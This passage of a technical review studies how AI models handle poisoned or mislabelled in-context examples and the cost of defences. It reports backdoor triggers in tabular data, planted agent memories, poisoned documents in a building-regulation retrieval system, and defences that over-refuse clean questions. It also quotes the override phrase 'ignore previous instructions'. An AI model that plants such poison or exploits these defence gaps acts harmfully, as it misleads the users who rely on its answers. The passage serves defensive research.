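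A backdoor needed far fewer rows. With 10 poisoned rows out of 2,000, the models classified 96% to 100% of malicious connections containing the trigger as harmless. On the first data set, accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed above 99.8% even when a fifth of the rows were poisoned. The strongest trigger was an extreme value that real traffic would rarely contain, so a check for unusual values might catch it.

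Nassiri and colleagues also tested the backdoor on XGBoost, another conventional tree-based method, and it never worked, but for this test they trained XGBoost only on clean rows. Alparslan's results are better evidence about trained models, because all the models in that study were trained on the planted rows.

Nassiri and colleagues' most restrictive test let the attacker choose only which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context. They filled up to 20% of the context with the rows closest to the opposite class, to try to blur the boundary. This caused no systematic loss of accuracy. TabPFN-2.5's accuracy went from 99.8% to 99.6% on one data set and stayed at 99.9% on the other, and accuracy on the hardest tenth of cases didn't decline steadily either.

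Choosing rows could still do harm. Nassiri and colleagues tried only one way of choosing them, on tasks that the models found very easy, and always kept the two classes balanced. An attacker who could select rows from only one class might do much more harm, as Liu's prompts with eight identical labels did to language models.

### Damage depends on the attacker

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of changes that an attacker can make, and $A(a)$ the accuracy after a change $a$. The damage from the worst of them is

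$$D_{\mathcal{A}} = A_0 - \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} A(a).$$

If random errors come from the same set, their average damage can't be larger than $D_{\mathcal{A}}$ and will usually be smaller. Published attacks give only a lower bound on $D_{\mathcal{A}}$, because a better search might find a more damaging attack. The set grows with the attacker's access, from a few words in a pool to the whole prompt.

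A larger $D$ lowers the break-even share, $q^* = G/(G+D)$. The denominator, $G+D$, is the drop that He and colleagues measured. For Llama-2-7B, the drop was 14.4 points with random labels and 56.8 with synonym edits, so the break-even share with synonym edits is about a quarter of the share with random labels, whatever the gain. If correct examples add 10 points, the share falls from 69% with random labels to 18% with synonym edits. For GPT-4, with a gain of 2 points, it would fall from 47% to 19%.

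The tabular and regression experiments can't provide values for $D$ in this sense. Without labelled examples, their models don't know what to predict, so there is no zero-shot baseline and no safe alternative to using the examples. The experiments also expose a weakness in the formula, which counts every error equally and assumes that bad examples appear in typical prompts. If an attacker poisons one loan application in 10,000, almost any positive gain justifies using the examples under the formula, but the attacker may have chosen the largest loan.

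## What do filtering, voting and retraining cost when the examples are good?

A filter that discards the examples in suspicious prompts is an imperfect selector like the one described earlier, with a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ on good prompts and a miss rate $\beta$ on corrupted ones. If the model answers flagged prompts zero-shot, the system's net gain over the zero-shot baseline is

$$(1-q)(1-\alpha)\,G - q\,\beta\,D.$$

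The table shows points gained or lost relative to zero-shot, using the invented values from before ($G = 15$ and $D = 25$) and a filter with $\alpha = 20\%$ and $\beta = 30\%$.

| Corrupted share q | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +14.6 | +11.8 |
| 10% | +11.0 | +10.05 |
| 30% | +3.0 | +6.15 |
| 50% | −5.0 | +2.25 |
| 65% | −11.0 | −0.7 |

The filter is more accurate than using every example when the accuracy it saves on bad prompts, $q(1-\beta)D$, exceeds the accuracy it loses on good ones, $(1-q)\alpha G$. Here, that happens when more than 14.6% of prompts are corrupted. Above 61.5%, ignoring all examples would be more accurate. If only 1% of prompts are corrupted, a filter with the same miss rate must discard fewer than 1.2% of the good prompts to be more accurate than using every example.

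Many defences replace a single example, hide one stored memory or refuse to answer, rather than discarding the whole set of examples. A false alarm can therefore lower accuracy by much less than $G$ or by much more.

### Replacing doubtful examples

A model usually gives a lower probability to a question with a wrong answer than to the same question with the right one. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, use this to find wrong answers in a pool. They measure it with perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens $z_1,\dots,z_n$, this is

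$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(z_i \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely options.

Perplexity also depends on the subject. A hard mathematics question with the right answer can have a higher perplexity than an everyday question with a wrong one. Local perplexity ranking therefore compares each example only with similar ones:

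1. Choose candidate examples in the usual way, such as by taking those closest to the user's question.
2. For each candidate, find its four nearest neighbours in the pool.
3. Rank the five examples by perplexity, from lowest to highest.
4. Keep the candidate if it falls in the lower half.
5. Otherwise, replace it with its nearest neighbour from the lower half.

Because the ranking is relative, the method replaces roughly half of the candidates even when every answer in the pool is correct. That would be a very high false-alarm rate for a filter, but a false alarm does little harm here because the replacement is another example on nearly the same subject.

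The table shows the share of exactly correct answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over six question-answering and code-writing tasks. The averages are calculated from the paper's results for prompts that use the examples most similar to the question. "Irrelevant" errors are answers taken from another task, and "plausible" errors are related but wrong answers written by GPT-4.

| Wrong answers in the pool | No ranking | Local ranking | Change |
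|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 42.2 | −0.5 |
| 20% irrelevant | 33.8 | 40.1 | +6.3 |
| 60% irrelevant | 15.4 | 26.9 | +11.5 |
| 20% plausible | 39.5 | 40.7 | +1.3 |
| 60% plausible | 30.1 | 34.2 | +4.1 |

On the clean pool, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points on one task to a gain of 1.4 on another, so the average loss is small and may be zero. The benefit is much smaller for plausible errors, which are probably more common in practice.

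Gao and colleagues also tried a stricter method, which picks the examples with the lowest perplexity from a large set of candidates. On the four question-answering and reading tasks, accuracy with a clean pool was 44.0% without ranking, 43.9% with local ranking and 40.6% with the stricter method. When 60% of the answers were irrelevant, the order reversed, and accuracy was 18.1%, 28.4% and 31.8% respectively. The stricter method removes more errors but picks somewhat less relevant examples, which lowers accuracy when there are no errors to remove.

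Local ranking depends on most of the neighbours being correct. When 90% of the answers were irrelevant, it added less than a point. Gao and colleagues simulated accidental errors, but an attacker could plant several similar false examples. These would be one another's nearest neighbours, so the method would compare each false example with other false ones.

Attribution scores work differently, by measuring how each example affects the model's answers. The simplest kind leaves out one example at a time. For a set of check questions with trusted answers, the score of example $i$ is the average of

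$$p(\text{right answer} \mid \text{all examples}) - p(\text{right answer} \mid \text{all except } i).$$

If the right answer gets a probability of 0.60 with all ten examples and 0.72 without the fourth, the fourth example scores −0.12 and is probably harmful. This method can catch correctly labelled examples that mislead the model, such as the reversed film reviews of Qiu and colleagues. But it needs check questions with trusted answers and, with ten examples, eleven runs per question. It can also miss a false example that appears twice, since removing either copy leaves the other in place. In a clean pool, some good examples will score slightly below zero by chance, so a cutoff at zero would discard them.

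Throwing out suspicious examples without replacing them can greatly reduce accuracy. Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier on clean labels for a tenth of the data and discarded any example whose label had a probability below 30% under the classifier. As an alternative, they trained a version of GPT-2 to take ten examples at once and rewrite their labels. The table gives the accuracy (%) of GPT-Neo, an older model with 2.7 billion parameters.

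| Task | Wrong labels | No repair | Discard | Relabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | None | 70.3 | 44.6 | 71.1 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | Half | 52.5 | 32.8 | 67.4 |
| Film reviews, five classes (SST-5) | None | 35.6 | 34.3 | 36.6 |
| Film reviews, five classes (SST-5) | Half | 26.4 | 32.9 | 36.2 |
| Hate-speech tweets | None | 65.7 | 61.5 | 64.2 |
| Hate-speech tweets | Half | 50.3 | 57.7 | 64.0 |

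On the paraphrase task, discarding examples lowered accuracy at every noise level Kang and colleagues tested, and by 26 points when every label was correct. They attribute this to the imperfect classifier. But the classifier predicted about 82% of the labels correctly, so it doesn't seem to have discarded enough good examples to explain a drop below chance. Perhaps most of the discarded examples came from one class, which left the prompts as unbalanced as those that caused errors in Liu's experiments.

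Relabelling lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points when the examples were clean and raised it a lot when they were noisy. Accuracy sometimes rose even when the new labels were worse. On film reviews, relabelling reduced the share of correct labels from 90% to 67%, yet GPT-Neo's accuracy rose from 33.6% to 36.8%. The relabelling model had learned the task from clean data, so its labels may have been more consistent even when they were wrong. An operator would need similar clean data, which for the tweets meant about 900 labelled examples.

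### Voting

Voting limits how many answers a bad example can affect. Suppose a system splits 15 examples into five groups of three, asks the model the same question once with each group, and returns the majority answer. Changing one example can then change only one vote. If the vote was 4–1, changing one group makes it 3–2 at worst, so the majority answer stays the same, but changing two groups can make it 2–3. If the vote was unanimous, changing two groups cannot change the majority answer. With two possible answers and a lead of $v$ votes, changing $c$ groups cannot change the majority answer whenever $v > 2c$.

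This guarantees that the answer stays the same, even if it is wrong. It requires the system to assign examples to groups without using anything an attacker can edit.

Each vote is based on three examples instead of fifteen, which can lower its accuracy. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 gained 3.7 points over zero-shot from one demonstration and 6.9 from the full few-shot prompt, so a vote based on a single example would have lost nearly half the gain. Combining the votes can recover some of that loss if the groups of examples lead to mistakes on different questions. The loss should be small on tasks where a few representative examples are enough, as Dikaios and colleagues found for several models.

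Small groups can also be unbalanced. If eight of the 15 examples are positive and seven negative, a random group of three has a 20% chance of containing only one class, so on average one of the five groups will. Sorting the examples by label before grouping them would fix this but weaken the guarantee, because an attacker who flipped one label could then move an example to another group and affect two votes.

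*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) uses voting to protect the memory of an AI agent, which stores text from past conversations and retrieves it later to use as facts or demonstrations. In the first of the defence's two parts, the server adds a cryptographic signature to every memory saved through the normal route and ignores memories without a valid one. In tests on 15 invented company policies, this cut the success rate of attackers who wrote directly to the database from 93–100% to zero, while accuracy on clean questions stayed at 90%.

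Signatures can't stop an ordinary user from telling the agent something false, because the agent signs what it saves. The defence therefore also retrieves 20 memories, draws five at random, answers the question, and repeats this until it has five answers. If one of the 20 memories is planted, each draw includes it with probability 5/20, or 25%. The planted memory can win a majority only if it appears in at least three of the five draws, which has a probability of

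$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(0.25)^i(0.75)^{5-i} = 10.4\%.$$

Attacks succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker adds memories or the store shrinks. With three planted memories among 20, the limit on the attack success rate is 68.4%. With one planted among 11, the limit is 41.5%, and the measured rate was 37.8%.

Voting worked badly when the system counted only identical answers as agreeing. Three clean runs might produce three different wordings of "I don't know", while two poisoned runs produce the same false spending limit word for word. The false answer then wins with two votes, against one for each of the others. In a single run of the 15 scenarios, attacks succeeded 93.3% of the time with exact matching, but 13.3% when the model that had written the answers also sorted them into "correct", "malicious" and "neither" before the count. The 13.3% was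 low by chance, since 30 repetitions gave 37.8%, but that is still far below 93.3%. A classifier that must return one of a few fixed labels wouldn't have the wording problem, because answers that agree would be identical.

It isn't clear how this sorting would work outside an experiment, because a model that could tell a correct spending limit from a malicious one would already have the answer. A deployed system would probably have to group answers by meaning without determining which is true.

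With both parts switched on, accuracy on clean questions fell from 90% to 85%. Sharma attributes this to the random draws, which leave out useful memories. But if the 80 clean trials were divided equally among the four setups, the drop is only one question out of 20. The increase in computation is more certain, since each question takes ten model calls instead of one.

Sharma also argues that no fixed filter that judges only a memory's content can guarantee protection, because an attacker can always write fluent, relevant text that passes. As stated, the theorem does not hold for a filter that rejects every memory, which is safe but loses the whole gain. The argument still applies to filters that must accept plausible new text to be useful.

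### Changing how much the model relies on context

Operators can also adjust the model's attention without deleting any heads. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%. The attention temperature, $\tau$, divides the scores before this conversion, so a higher temperature spreads attention more evenly. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 88% and 12% at $\tau = 1$, and 73% and 27% at $\tau = 2$.

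Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, calculated the best temperature for a simplified one-layer transformer that predicts a number from examples. Its average squared error has the form

$$\frac{a}{\tau^2} - \frac{b}{\tau} + c,$$

which is lowest at $\tau = 2a/b$. Noise in the examples' answers raises $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, so noisier examples call for a higher temperature. As $\tau$ grows, the error approaches $c$, as if the model were ignoring the examples.

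As an invented example, let $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, with $a = 1$ for clean examples and $a = 2$ for noisy ones. Leaving out noise in the test answer, the error at $\tau = 1$ is 0 with clean examples and 1 with noisy ones, so the noisy examples are useless. At $\tau = 2$, the errors are 0.25 and 0.5. The higher temperature makes the noisy examples useful again but loses a quarter of the benefit of the clean ones. Demir and Doğan also report that adjusting the temperature helped GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B answer questions with noisy demonstrations. Still, the formula implies that no single temperature is best for both clean and noisy prompts.

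Further training can teach a model to distinguish between good and bad context, at least when it can check the context against what it knows. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, built a benchmark called MIST to measure this ability. It asks each of 1,000 questions four times: with no context, with a hint towards the right answer, with a hint towards a plausible wrong answer, and with an irrelevant note. The hints look like search results, answer keys or lecture notes rather than demonstrations. MIST also takes the questions that a model gets right without context and measures how many it gets wrong after a misleading hint.

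Their training method, SCOPE, starts with questions that the model gets right on its own but wrong after a misleading hint. It pairs a correct reply to each question with the model's own misled reply, then trains the model to prefer the correct one in all four versions of the prompt, in equal proportions. For comparison, Sun and colleagues trained other copies of the model only on the misleading version, and also tried adding a warning to the prompt. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows the share of right answers lost to misleading hints.

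| Model | Defence | No context | Correct hint | Misleading hint | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 94.5 | 98.1 | 62.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Warning in prompt | 92.8 | 96.5 | 80.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Misleading-only training | 91.7 | 95.4 | 80.5 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | SCOPE | 95.0 | 98.1 | 80.7 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 69.5 | 78.5 | 54.4 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Warning in prompt | 69.0 | 77.2 | 62.0 | 21.6 |
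| Llama-3.2-3B | Misleading-only training | 70.9 | 56.4 | 63.3 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SCOPE | 72.0 | 80.0 | 63.1 | 20.6 |

Training Llama-3.2-3B only on misleading hints lowered its accuracy with correct hints from 78.5% to 56.4%, well below its 70.9% with no context. Yet this version would have ranked best of the four on a test that used only misleading hints. The same training lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy with correct hints by less than 3 points, so such a large drop isn't inevitable.

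SCOPE avoided this loss on both models. But with misleading hints, it did only 0.5 and 1.1 points better than the warning, which is within the margin of error. Its main advantage over the warning was preserving more accuracy with correct hints and with no context. Sun and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so some of these differences could change if they repeated the training.

SCOPE can reject a false hint about arithmetic because the question determines the answer. It can't tell which answer is right for the film distributor and the magazine, because their identical prompts have different right answers. A company's private labels pose the same problem, because nothing the model learned in training can show whether they are right.

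Leading models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% with no context, 98.5% with correct hints and 86.1% with misleading ones. By the break-even formula, it would do better without hints like these once more than about 20% of them are misleading.

### What happens to ordinary questions

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) examined the drawbacks of four defences when nobody is attacking, using an agent that remembered long, harmless conversations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the memories, answered the questions and ran the two defences that needed a language model.

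Two of the defences never blocked anything. One searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which didn't occur in the conversations. The other was meant to block text that hadn't come from the user, but the data set doesn't record where text came from, so it treated everything as the user's. The second defence therefore did no harm in this test, but that is little evidence of how it would perform in use.

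In a third defence, the model judged whether each new message looked suspicious, and 9 of 2,250 messages were blocked. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit because blocking a message changes which memories the agent writes afterwards. Even when nothing was blocked, random differences between memory stores changed accuracy on one conversation by up to 9 points.

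The fourth defence, a reranker, prompted the model to decide whether to trust each retrieved memory, without showing it the question or the original message. It dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, but this removed at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of these removals, and Bhowmik settled four unclear cases. Only two removals were justified. Of the other 48, 26 involved a memory relevant to the question. In three of those 26, the agent answered correctly without the defence but wrongly with it.

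Even so, overall accuracy changed by +0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +3.8. Each question normally came with ten memories, so losing one usually did little harm. A 14.9% false-alarm rate would do far more harm in a filter that discarded every example. The interval also doesn't rule out a loss of 2 points. The study included no attacks, so its results can't establish whether the reranker would preserve enough accuracy under attack to justify a loss of that size.

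Such small effects are easy to mismeasure. In an earlier version of the study, the reranker appeared to lower performance by 4.4 points, but the defended and undefended agents used different models. Bhowmik later found that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points.

Other defences have reduced performance much more. Bhowmik cites an AgentDojo benchmark result in which false alarms from a detector of malicious instructions cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. An even larger loss appears in a master's thesis by Yingyan He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. The system in the thesis answered questions about UK building rules, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, using passages and a network of facts extracted from official documents. Attackers added documents with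 false information. An attack counted as successful if the answer gave the attacker's value, left out the correct one and wasn't a refusal.

One defence, a source filter, accepted passages only from registered documents. Another, a citation check, used a separate model to compare each answer with the passages it cited, and withheld answers that those passages didn't clearly support. All figures are percentages, and refusals count as wrong answers.

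| Defence | Attack success | Refused, poisoned | Correct, poisoned | Correct, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 89.7 |
| Source filter | 2.3 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 92.3 |
| Citation check | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Both | 0.0 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 32.1 |

Using both defences gave the best result on attack success, but the system answered fewer questions correctly than the undefended one, whether the questions were poisoned or clean. It would therefore be less accurate at any rate of attack. A version with a third layer also reduced attack success to zero, but it withheld answers to 73% of clean questions. In the main experiment, the citation check never found a passage that contradicted an answer, and it withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm them.

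The source filter did much better, but it lost little accuracy partly because all the genuine documents in the test were registered, so there was no reason for the filter to reject them. In a harder test, Yingyan He added a genuine amendment without registering it and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system still answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was registered. The filter had blocked the amendment's passages, but the amendment's wording reached the model through descriptions in the network of facts, which the filter didn't check. Some of the poison got through in the same way. A variant of the filter that used this network differently lost 32 points on clean questions.

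Reports of attack success should always include clean accuracy and the refusal rate, because a system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero. For defences that remove context without refusing, Bhowmik's results are a reason to also report the share of questions that lose something, since accuracy alone can hide it.

Refusing to answer also lowers accuracy far more than discarding the examples. With the invented numbers from the start of this section, a false alarm lowers accuracy by 15 points on average if the system falls back on its zero-shot answer, but by 85 if it refuses. On a corrupted prompt, the fallback raises accuracy from 45% to 70%, while refusing lowers it to zero. Refusing makes sense only when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as it might for the width of an escape stair, and when the person asking can look up the rule elsewhere.

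## How does a risk-controlled system decide when to rely on the examples?

The system that Wynn and colleagues propose uses the examples when the model is confident enough in the resulting answer, and otherwise gives the zero-shot answer. Unlike a filter for bad examples, it doesn't inspect the examples themselves. A statistical test on labelled prompts determines the confidence threshold. If a threshold passes the test, the operator can say, with 95% confidence for example, that average accuracy will be no more than a chosen number of points below the zero-shot baseline.

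### From layers to an answer

The system reads the whole prompt, demonstrations included, and checks the model's answer layer by layer:

1. Begin at the first layer that allows an exit.
2. Apply the model's output step to this layer, which gives a probability for each allowed label.
3. If the highest probability (the confidence) is at least $\lambda$, return that label and skip the remaining layers.
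4. Otherwise, move to the next layer and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. If even the last layer falls short of $\lambda$, discard the demonstrations, run the model on the question alone and return its zero-shot answer.

Step 3 is an early exit, $\lambda$ is the exit threshold, and step 5 is the fallback. Developers already used early exits to save computation, but any system that reached the last layer returned that layer's answer regardless of confidence.

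For the film magazine whose examples have swapped labels, the right answer to "A warm, funny film" is still POS, and we assume the model also answers POS without examples. The confidences below are invented, and we let the model exit at only five of its 32 layers to keep the table short.

| Layer | Leading answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | POS | 0.64 |
| 20 | POS | 0.78 |
| 24 | NEG | 0.60 |
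| 28 | NEG | 0.85 |
| 32 | NEG | 0.93 |

With $\lambda = 0.7$, the system correctly returns POS from layer 20 because it stops before overthinking sets in. With $\lambda$ at 0.8 or 0.9, it waits for a later layer and incorrectly returns NEG. With $\lambda = 0.95$, no layer's confidence is high enough, so the system discards the examples and returns POS again.

At the extremes, the threshold no longer separates prompts by confidence. With $K$ labels, the highest probability is never below $1/K$, so any threshold up to $1/K$ makes every prompt exit at the first permitted layer. On a two-class task, all thresholds from 0 to 0.5 therefore have the same effect. With a threshold of $\lambda = 1$, nearly every prompt goes to the fallback, except those whose confidence the computer rounds to exactly 1. The system then has the zero-shot model's accuracy but uses more compute, because it processes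 the full prompt before discarding the examples.

Wynn and colleagues allow exits only in the second half of the model, from layer 16 of 32, because they found that earlier layers often gave wrong answers with high confidence. If the model could exit at those layers, the system would accept a confident mistake at layer 3 at almost any threshold, and a threshold high enough to reject it would also reject good answers from later layers. They describe the halfway point as an empirical choice that may not suit other applications. In Llama-2-7B, one of their four models, the critical layers begin at around layer 13, so the false labels may already have had some effect by layer 16.

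Like Halawi and colleagues, Wynn and colleagues correct for the model's bias toward certain labels before comparing its confidence with $\lambda$. Without the correction, accuracy and confidence were unstable from one layer to the next.

They tried two other measures of confidence, the gap between the two highest probabilities and the entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability), and found that risk control worked equally well with all three. But the comparison they report uses hate-speech tweets, which have only two labels. With two labels, all three measures depend only on the higher probability, so every threshold on one measure has an exact equivalent on the others. For example, a gap of 0.8 always means a confidence of 0.9. Testing whether the choice of measure matters would require a task with three or more labels.

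Answers of several tokens need a further rule, because each token can exit at a different layer and some may never reach $\lambda$. Wynn and colleagues tested three rules for when to discard the passage, using T5-Large, an older Google model, on questions about short passages. When the system discarded the passage if any token stayed below $\lambda$, it did so every time unless $\lambda$ was zero. When it used the tokens' average confidence instead, it discarded the passage about 80% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$ and always above 0.5. They chose to discard the passage only if every token stays below $\lambda$, which happened on 1–2% of the questions that the passage could answer and 2–3% of those that it couldn't. This rule keeps most of the benefit of good passages but may be too lenient with bad ones, since the zero-shot model did better on about 20% of the unanswerable questions at $\lambda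 = 0.5$.

### Measuring loss against the zero-shot answer

To choose $\lambda$, the operator needs a measure of how much harm the examples do. Counting a wrong answer as an error of 1 and a right answer as 0, Wynn and colleagues define the context-aware loss on a question as

$$\ell(\lambda) = \text{error of the system with the examples} - \text{error of the zero-shot model}.$$

The loss is 1 if the examples led the system to replace a right answer with a wrong one, −1 if they led it to correct a wrong one, and 0 if both answers are right or both are wrong. The risk $R(\lambda)$ is the expected loss over all prompts. If $h$ is the share of prompts harmed and $g$ the share helped, then

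$$R(\lambda) = h - g.$$

The operator chooses a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, and looks for a threshold whose risk is at most $\varepsilon$.

This extends the break-even rule. A system that used every example and always gave the last layer's answer would have a risk of $qD - (1-q)G$, which is zero at the break-even share. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, it could go on using every example until the corrupted share reached

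$$\frac{G+\varepsilon}{G+D}.$$

With the hypothetical gain of 15 points and loss of 25, a tolerance of 5 points raises this limit from 37.5% to 50%. At 50%, using the examples lowers average accuracy by 5 points, so an operator who wants the system to average at least zero-shot accuracy should set $\varepsilon$ to zero.

The loss doesn't help the system tell the film distributor from the magazine, since their prompts are identical. The labelled prompts used to choose $\lambda$ determine which of the two gets the right answer more often. If a swap counts as a mistake in most of those prompts, the test will favour thresholds that keep the system from following it.

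Earlier work on early exits measured loss against a different baseline, the full model's answer to the same prompt. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, introduced CALM, which lets a model stop early on easy tokens, aiming to keep the answer nearly as good as the full model's. With a tolerance of 0.05 on a news-summary task, their eight-layer model used an average of 1.7 decoder layers per token and ran an estimated 3.5 times faster. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, applied similar tests to image classifiers and other models. With 100 labelled images and a tolerance of 5%, they ran 46% fewer layers on average with a high-probability guarantee.

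Both papers use two kinds of loss. One measures how much the early answer differs from the full model's answer, and the other measures how much more error the early answer has than the full model's. The table compares these losses with the context-aware loss on a prompt with false examples. The right answer is POS, which is also the model's zero-shot answer.

| Early answer | Full model's answer to the same prompt | Disagreement with full model | Extra error over full model | Context-aware loss |
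|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | NEG | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| POS | NEG | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| POS | POS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NEG | POS | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, the false examples have led every layer to a wrong answer, but both older losses are zero because the early answer is no worse than the final one. In the row below, the system avoids the wrong answer by stopping early, and the disagreement loss counts this as a failure. Under either older loss, running every layer counts as perfectly safe by definition, even on a poisoned prompt.

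That was a reasonable choice for saving computation on ordinary inputs, where later layers usually do better. Jazbec and colleagues explicitly assume that average error never rises from one exit to the next, but overthinking violates this assumption. Still, their disagreement loss is practical because an operator can compute it without knowing the right answers. The context-aware loss requires a true answer for every prompt, as well as demonstrations like those that users will supply.

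### Learn then Test

To choose $\lambda$, the operator sets aside a collection of labelled prompts, called a calibration set. Each prompt needs only one run through all the layers and one zero-shot run, because the operator can use the recorded answers and confidences to work out what the system would have returned at any threshold.

Picking a threshold just because its average loss on the sample is below $\varepsilon$ is risky, since an unsafe threshold can look safe if the sample happens to contain easy prompts. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that at least one unsafe threshold will look safe. Suppose that all 20 thresholds on a list are unsafe and each has a 5% chance of looking safe. If these chances were independent, at least one threshold would look safe 64% of the time. The real figure would be lower because the system gives many of the same answers at neighbouring thresholds,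 but it could still be well above 5%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a set of hypothesis tests:

1. Fix a list of thresholds in advance. For each one, state the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds $\varepsilon$.
2. Use the calibration set to compute a p-value for each threshold. A small p-value means that an average loss this low would be unlikely if the null hypothesis were true.
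3. Correct for the number of tests and keep only the thresholds that pass.

The system treats a threshold as unsafe and rejects it unless there is enough data to show that it is safe. If no threshold passes, the operator can always give the zero-shot answer, whose context-aware loss is exactly zero.

A simple p-value comes from Hoeffding's inequality. It says that if $n$ independent losses lie between 0 and 1, their average falls at least $t$ below the true mean with a probability of at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Let $\hat R$ be the average loss on the calibration set. If the true risk is above $\varepsilon$, then $\hat R$ has fallen at least $\varepsilon - \hat R$ below it. Setting $t = \varepsilon - \hat R$ gives

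$$p = e^{-2n(\varepsilon-\hat R)^2} \quad \text{if } \hat R < \varepsilon,$$

and $p = 1$ otherwise. The p-value shrinks as the calibration set grows and as the measured loss falls further below the tolerance.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use a sharper version, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which is the smaller of two quantities:

$$e^{-n\,k(\hat R,\,\varepsilon)} \quad \text{and} \quad e \cdot P\big(\text{Bin}(n,\varepsilon) \le \lceil n\hat R \rceil\big),$$

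where, for $\hat R$ below $\varepsilon$,

$$k(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

$\text{Bin}(n,\varepsilon)$ is the number of successes in $n$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $\varepsilon$. The sharper version helps most when losses are rare. With 2,000 prompts, an average loss of 0.03 and a tolerance of 0.05, the simple formula gives $p = 0.20$, while the first of the two quantities is already below 0.0001. Hoeffding's inequality allows for losses that vary as much as fair coin flips, but losses between 0 and 1 that average 0.03 can't vary that much.

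The simplest correction for multiple tests is Bonferroni's. If the operator accepts a total error probability of $\delta$ and tests $N$ thresholds, a threshold passes only if its p-value is at most $\delta/N$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 20 thresholds, the limit is 0.0025. Even if all 20 thresholds are unsafe, the chance that any of them passes is at most $20 \times 0.0025 = 0.05$.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing $\delta$ among the thresholds. The operator orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, tests each one at the full $\delta$ and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the earliest unsafe one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. Schuster and colleagues use this method, starting from high thresholds and moving down in steps such as 0.05.

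Either correction leads to the same guarantee for the chosen threshold $\hat\lambda$:

$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability refers to the random choice of calibration prompts. With $\delta = 0.05$, at most one calibration set in 20 would give the operator a threshold whose true risk is above the tolerance. The guarantee holds however good the model is and whether or not its confidence is accurate, but only if future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. It is also marginal, meaning that it covers only the average over all future prompts.

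The guarantee covers all the passing thresholds at once, so the operator can choose any of them, even using the same data. Schuster et al. and Jazbec et al. choose the lowest, which makes the model exit earliest and saves the most computation. An operator who cares more about accuracy could take the threshold with the lowest average loss.

In the classification experiments, Wynn and colleagues use a random half of each data set for calibration. In their main setup, half of the prompts have correct demonstrations and half have permuted labels. The instruction explains what the arbitrary class names stand for, so the zero-shot model can still do the task. They don't report the value of $\delta$, the list of thresholds or the correction for multiple tests, all of which affect how cautious the system is.

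### When risk rises and falls with the threshold

Choosing $\lambda$ would be simpler if risk only fell as the threshold rose, because every threshold below a single crossing point would be unsafe and every threshold above it safe. Jazbec and colleagues use this property. For each threshold, they compute an upper limit on the risk that holds with probability $1-\delta$. They start at the highest threshold and move down for as long as the limit stays below $\varepsilon$. They can reach an unsafe threshold only by passing the crossing point, which can happen only if the limit is wrong there. The chance of this is at most $\delta$, however many thresholds they consider.

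Conformal risk control, a related method, also relies on risk falling steadily in its usual form. It picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss. With 2,000 prompts, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an average loss of 0.0495 is low enough, so the method is much less cautious than a test at the 5% level. In return, it guarantees only that the risk stays within the tolerance on average over many possible calibration sets. The operator's own calibration set could still produce an unsafe threshold fairly often.

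In the invented film example, the answer was right at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.95 but wrong at 0.8 and 0.9. If many prompts behave like this, the risk is low at both ends of the range and high in the middle. Wynn and colleagues found that the risk rose and fell as $\lambda$ changed in many of their models and data sets. An operator who picks the lowest threshold that looks safe could then be wrong at several separate thresholds, so a guarantee at one crossing point would not be enough.

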